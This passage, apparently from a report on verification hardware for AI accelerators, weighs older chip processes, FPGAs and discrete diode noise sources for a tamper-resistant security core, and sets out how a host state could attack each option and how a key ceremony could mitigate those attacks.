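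Flashbots estimates that the same chip can cost 20 times as much to make at 130 nm as at 28 nm, with a five- to tenfold disadvantage in power and speed. The lower speed hardly matters for attestation, because OpenTitan's 31-millisecond ML-DSA signature would take about 0.3 seconds at a tenth of the speed.

The loss of tamper resistance is more serious. Larger features make it easier for the host to probe wires and pick up electromagnetic leaks. A 130 nm core also can't be on the same die as a modern accelerator, so the host could try to separate the two or tamper with the connection. Petrie and Aarne add that when both are on the same mask, nobody can divert accelerators before the security hardware is installed. An older process therefore makes sense only with a strong enclosure around both chips.

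#### A reprogrammable chip

The states could buy ordinary reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) and load the core's design themselves. They could wait until after delivery to choose which part of the chip will hold the key. The factory would not know the location in advance, so a targeted trojan would be harder to plan. Inspectors could also buy samples anonymously because the chips are mass-produced.

But the chip itself is large and its design is usually secret. Stockebrand calls FPGAs hard to audit and worries about sabotage in the software that prepares their designs. A circuit on an FPGA also runs several times slower than the same circuit in fixed gates, which is acceptable here. The bigger problem is that most FPGAs load their design from separate memory at every start. A host could try to substitute its own design, and the circuitry that should prevent this is in the part that the states can't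 inspect.

#### A noise source made of separate parts

Cryptech, an open-source project to build a device that guards cryptographic keys, takes its noise circuit out of the chip. Its Alpha board combines an FPGA with a microcontroller, and Cryptech copied the noise generator and amplifier from Stockebrand's design. The circuit in Cryptech's *Noisy Diode entropy source* works like this:

1. A voltage pushes current backwards through a diode, which blocks it until it suddenly breaks down and conducts. The voltage then drops and the diode recovers. The exact moments are unpredictable.
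2. An amplifier raises the signal to 3.3 volts.
3. A trigger circuit turns the signal into clean steps between 0 and 1.
4. A digital circuit measures the time between upward steps. Cryptech prefers this to measuring the voltage, which drifts with temperature, power supply and age.

Inspectors can examine the signal at each of the first three stages, and according to Betrusted, a cheap oscilloscope is good enough for this type of source. They can also replace any part with one from another supplier. Stockebrand points out that a resistor with two terminals gives a saboteur far fewer options than an FPGA does. A saboteur could still hide a bare chip under a large component, so Stockebrand suggests cutting holes in the board or making it translucent. The digital circuit in step 4 still needs the same inspection as the rest of the core.

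Betrusted's noise source produces about 800,000 bits a second, fast enough to generate a 512-bit seed in under a millisecond. However, it needs 10 to 30 volts, and a nearby transmitter could impose a pattern on the noise. Betrusted thinks this is easy to prevent, and Cryptech specifies a metal shield around its own source. The diodes also age, and in *Comments on Alpha board schematics*, a message to Cryptech's developers, Strömbergson (2016) admits that nobody knew how fast.

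The Alpha has little protection against a hostile owner. Cryptech (2016) describes it as a development board with no tamper-resistant envelope or sensors. Stockebrand argues that a noise source doesn't need strong tamper protection, because it stores no secrets and a sealed one is impossible to audit. That reasoning doesn't work in a rival's building, because anyone who taps the wire while the module makes its key can record the bits, and a host could replace the whole noise source with only a brief interruption. Sealing the noise source inside the enclosure would prevent both attacks, but inspectors could then no longer reach it.

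The states could avoid this conflict by using the noise boards only at the key ceremony. Each state would bring its own board, and the module would hash both outputs together with its own noise. The states would then disable the port and take the boards home. After that, an unmasked core that signs deterministically needs no randomness, but a masked core would still depend on its internal generator for the masks.
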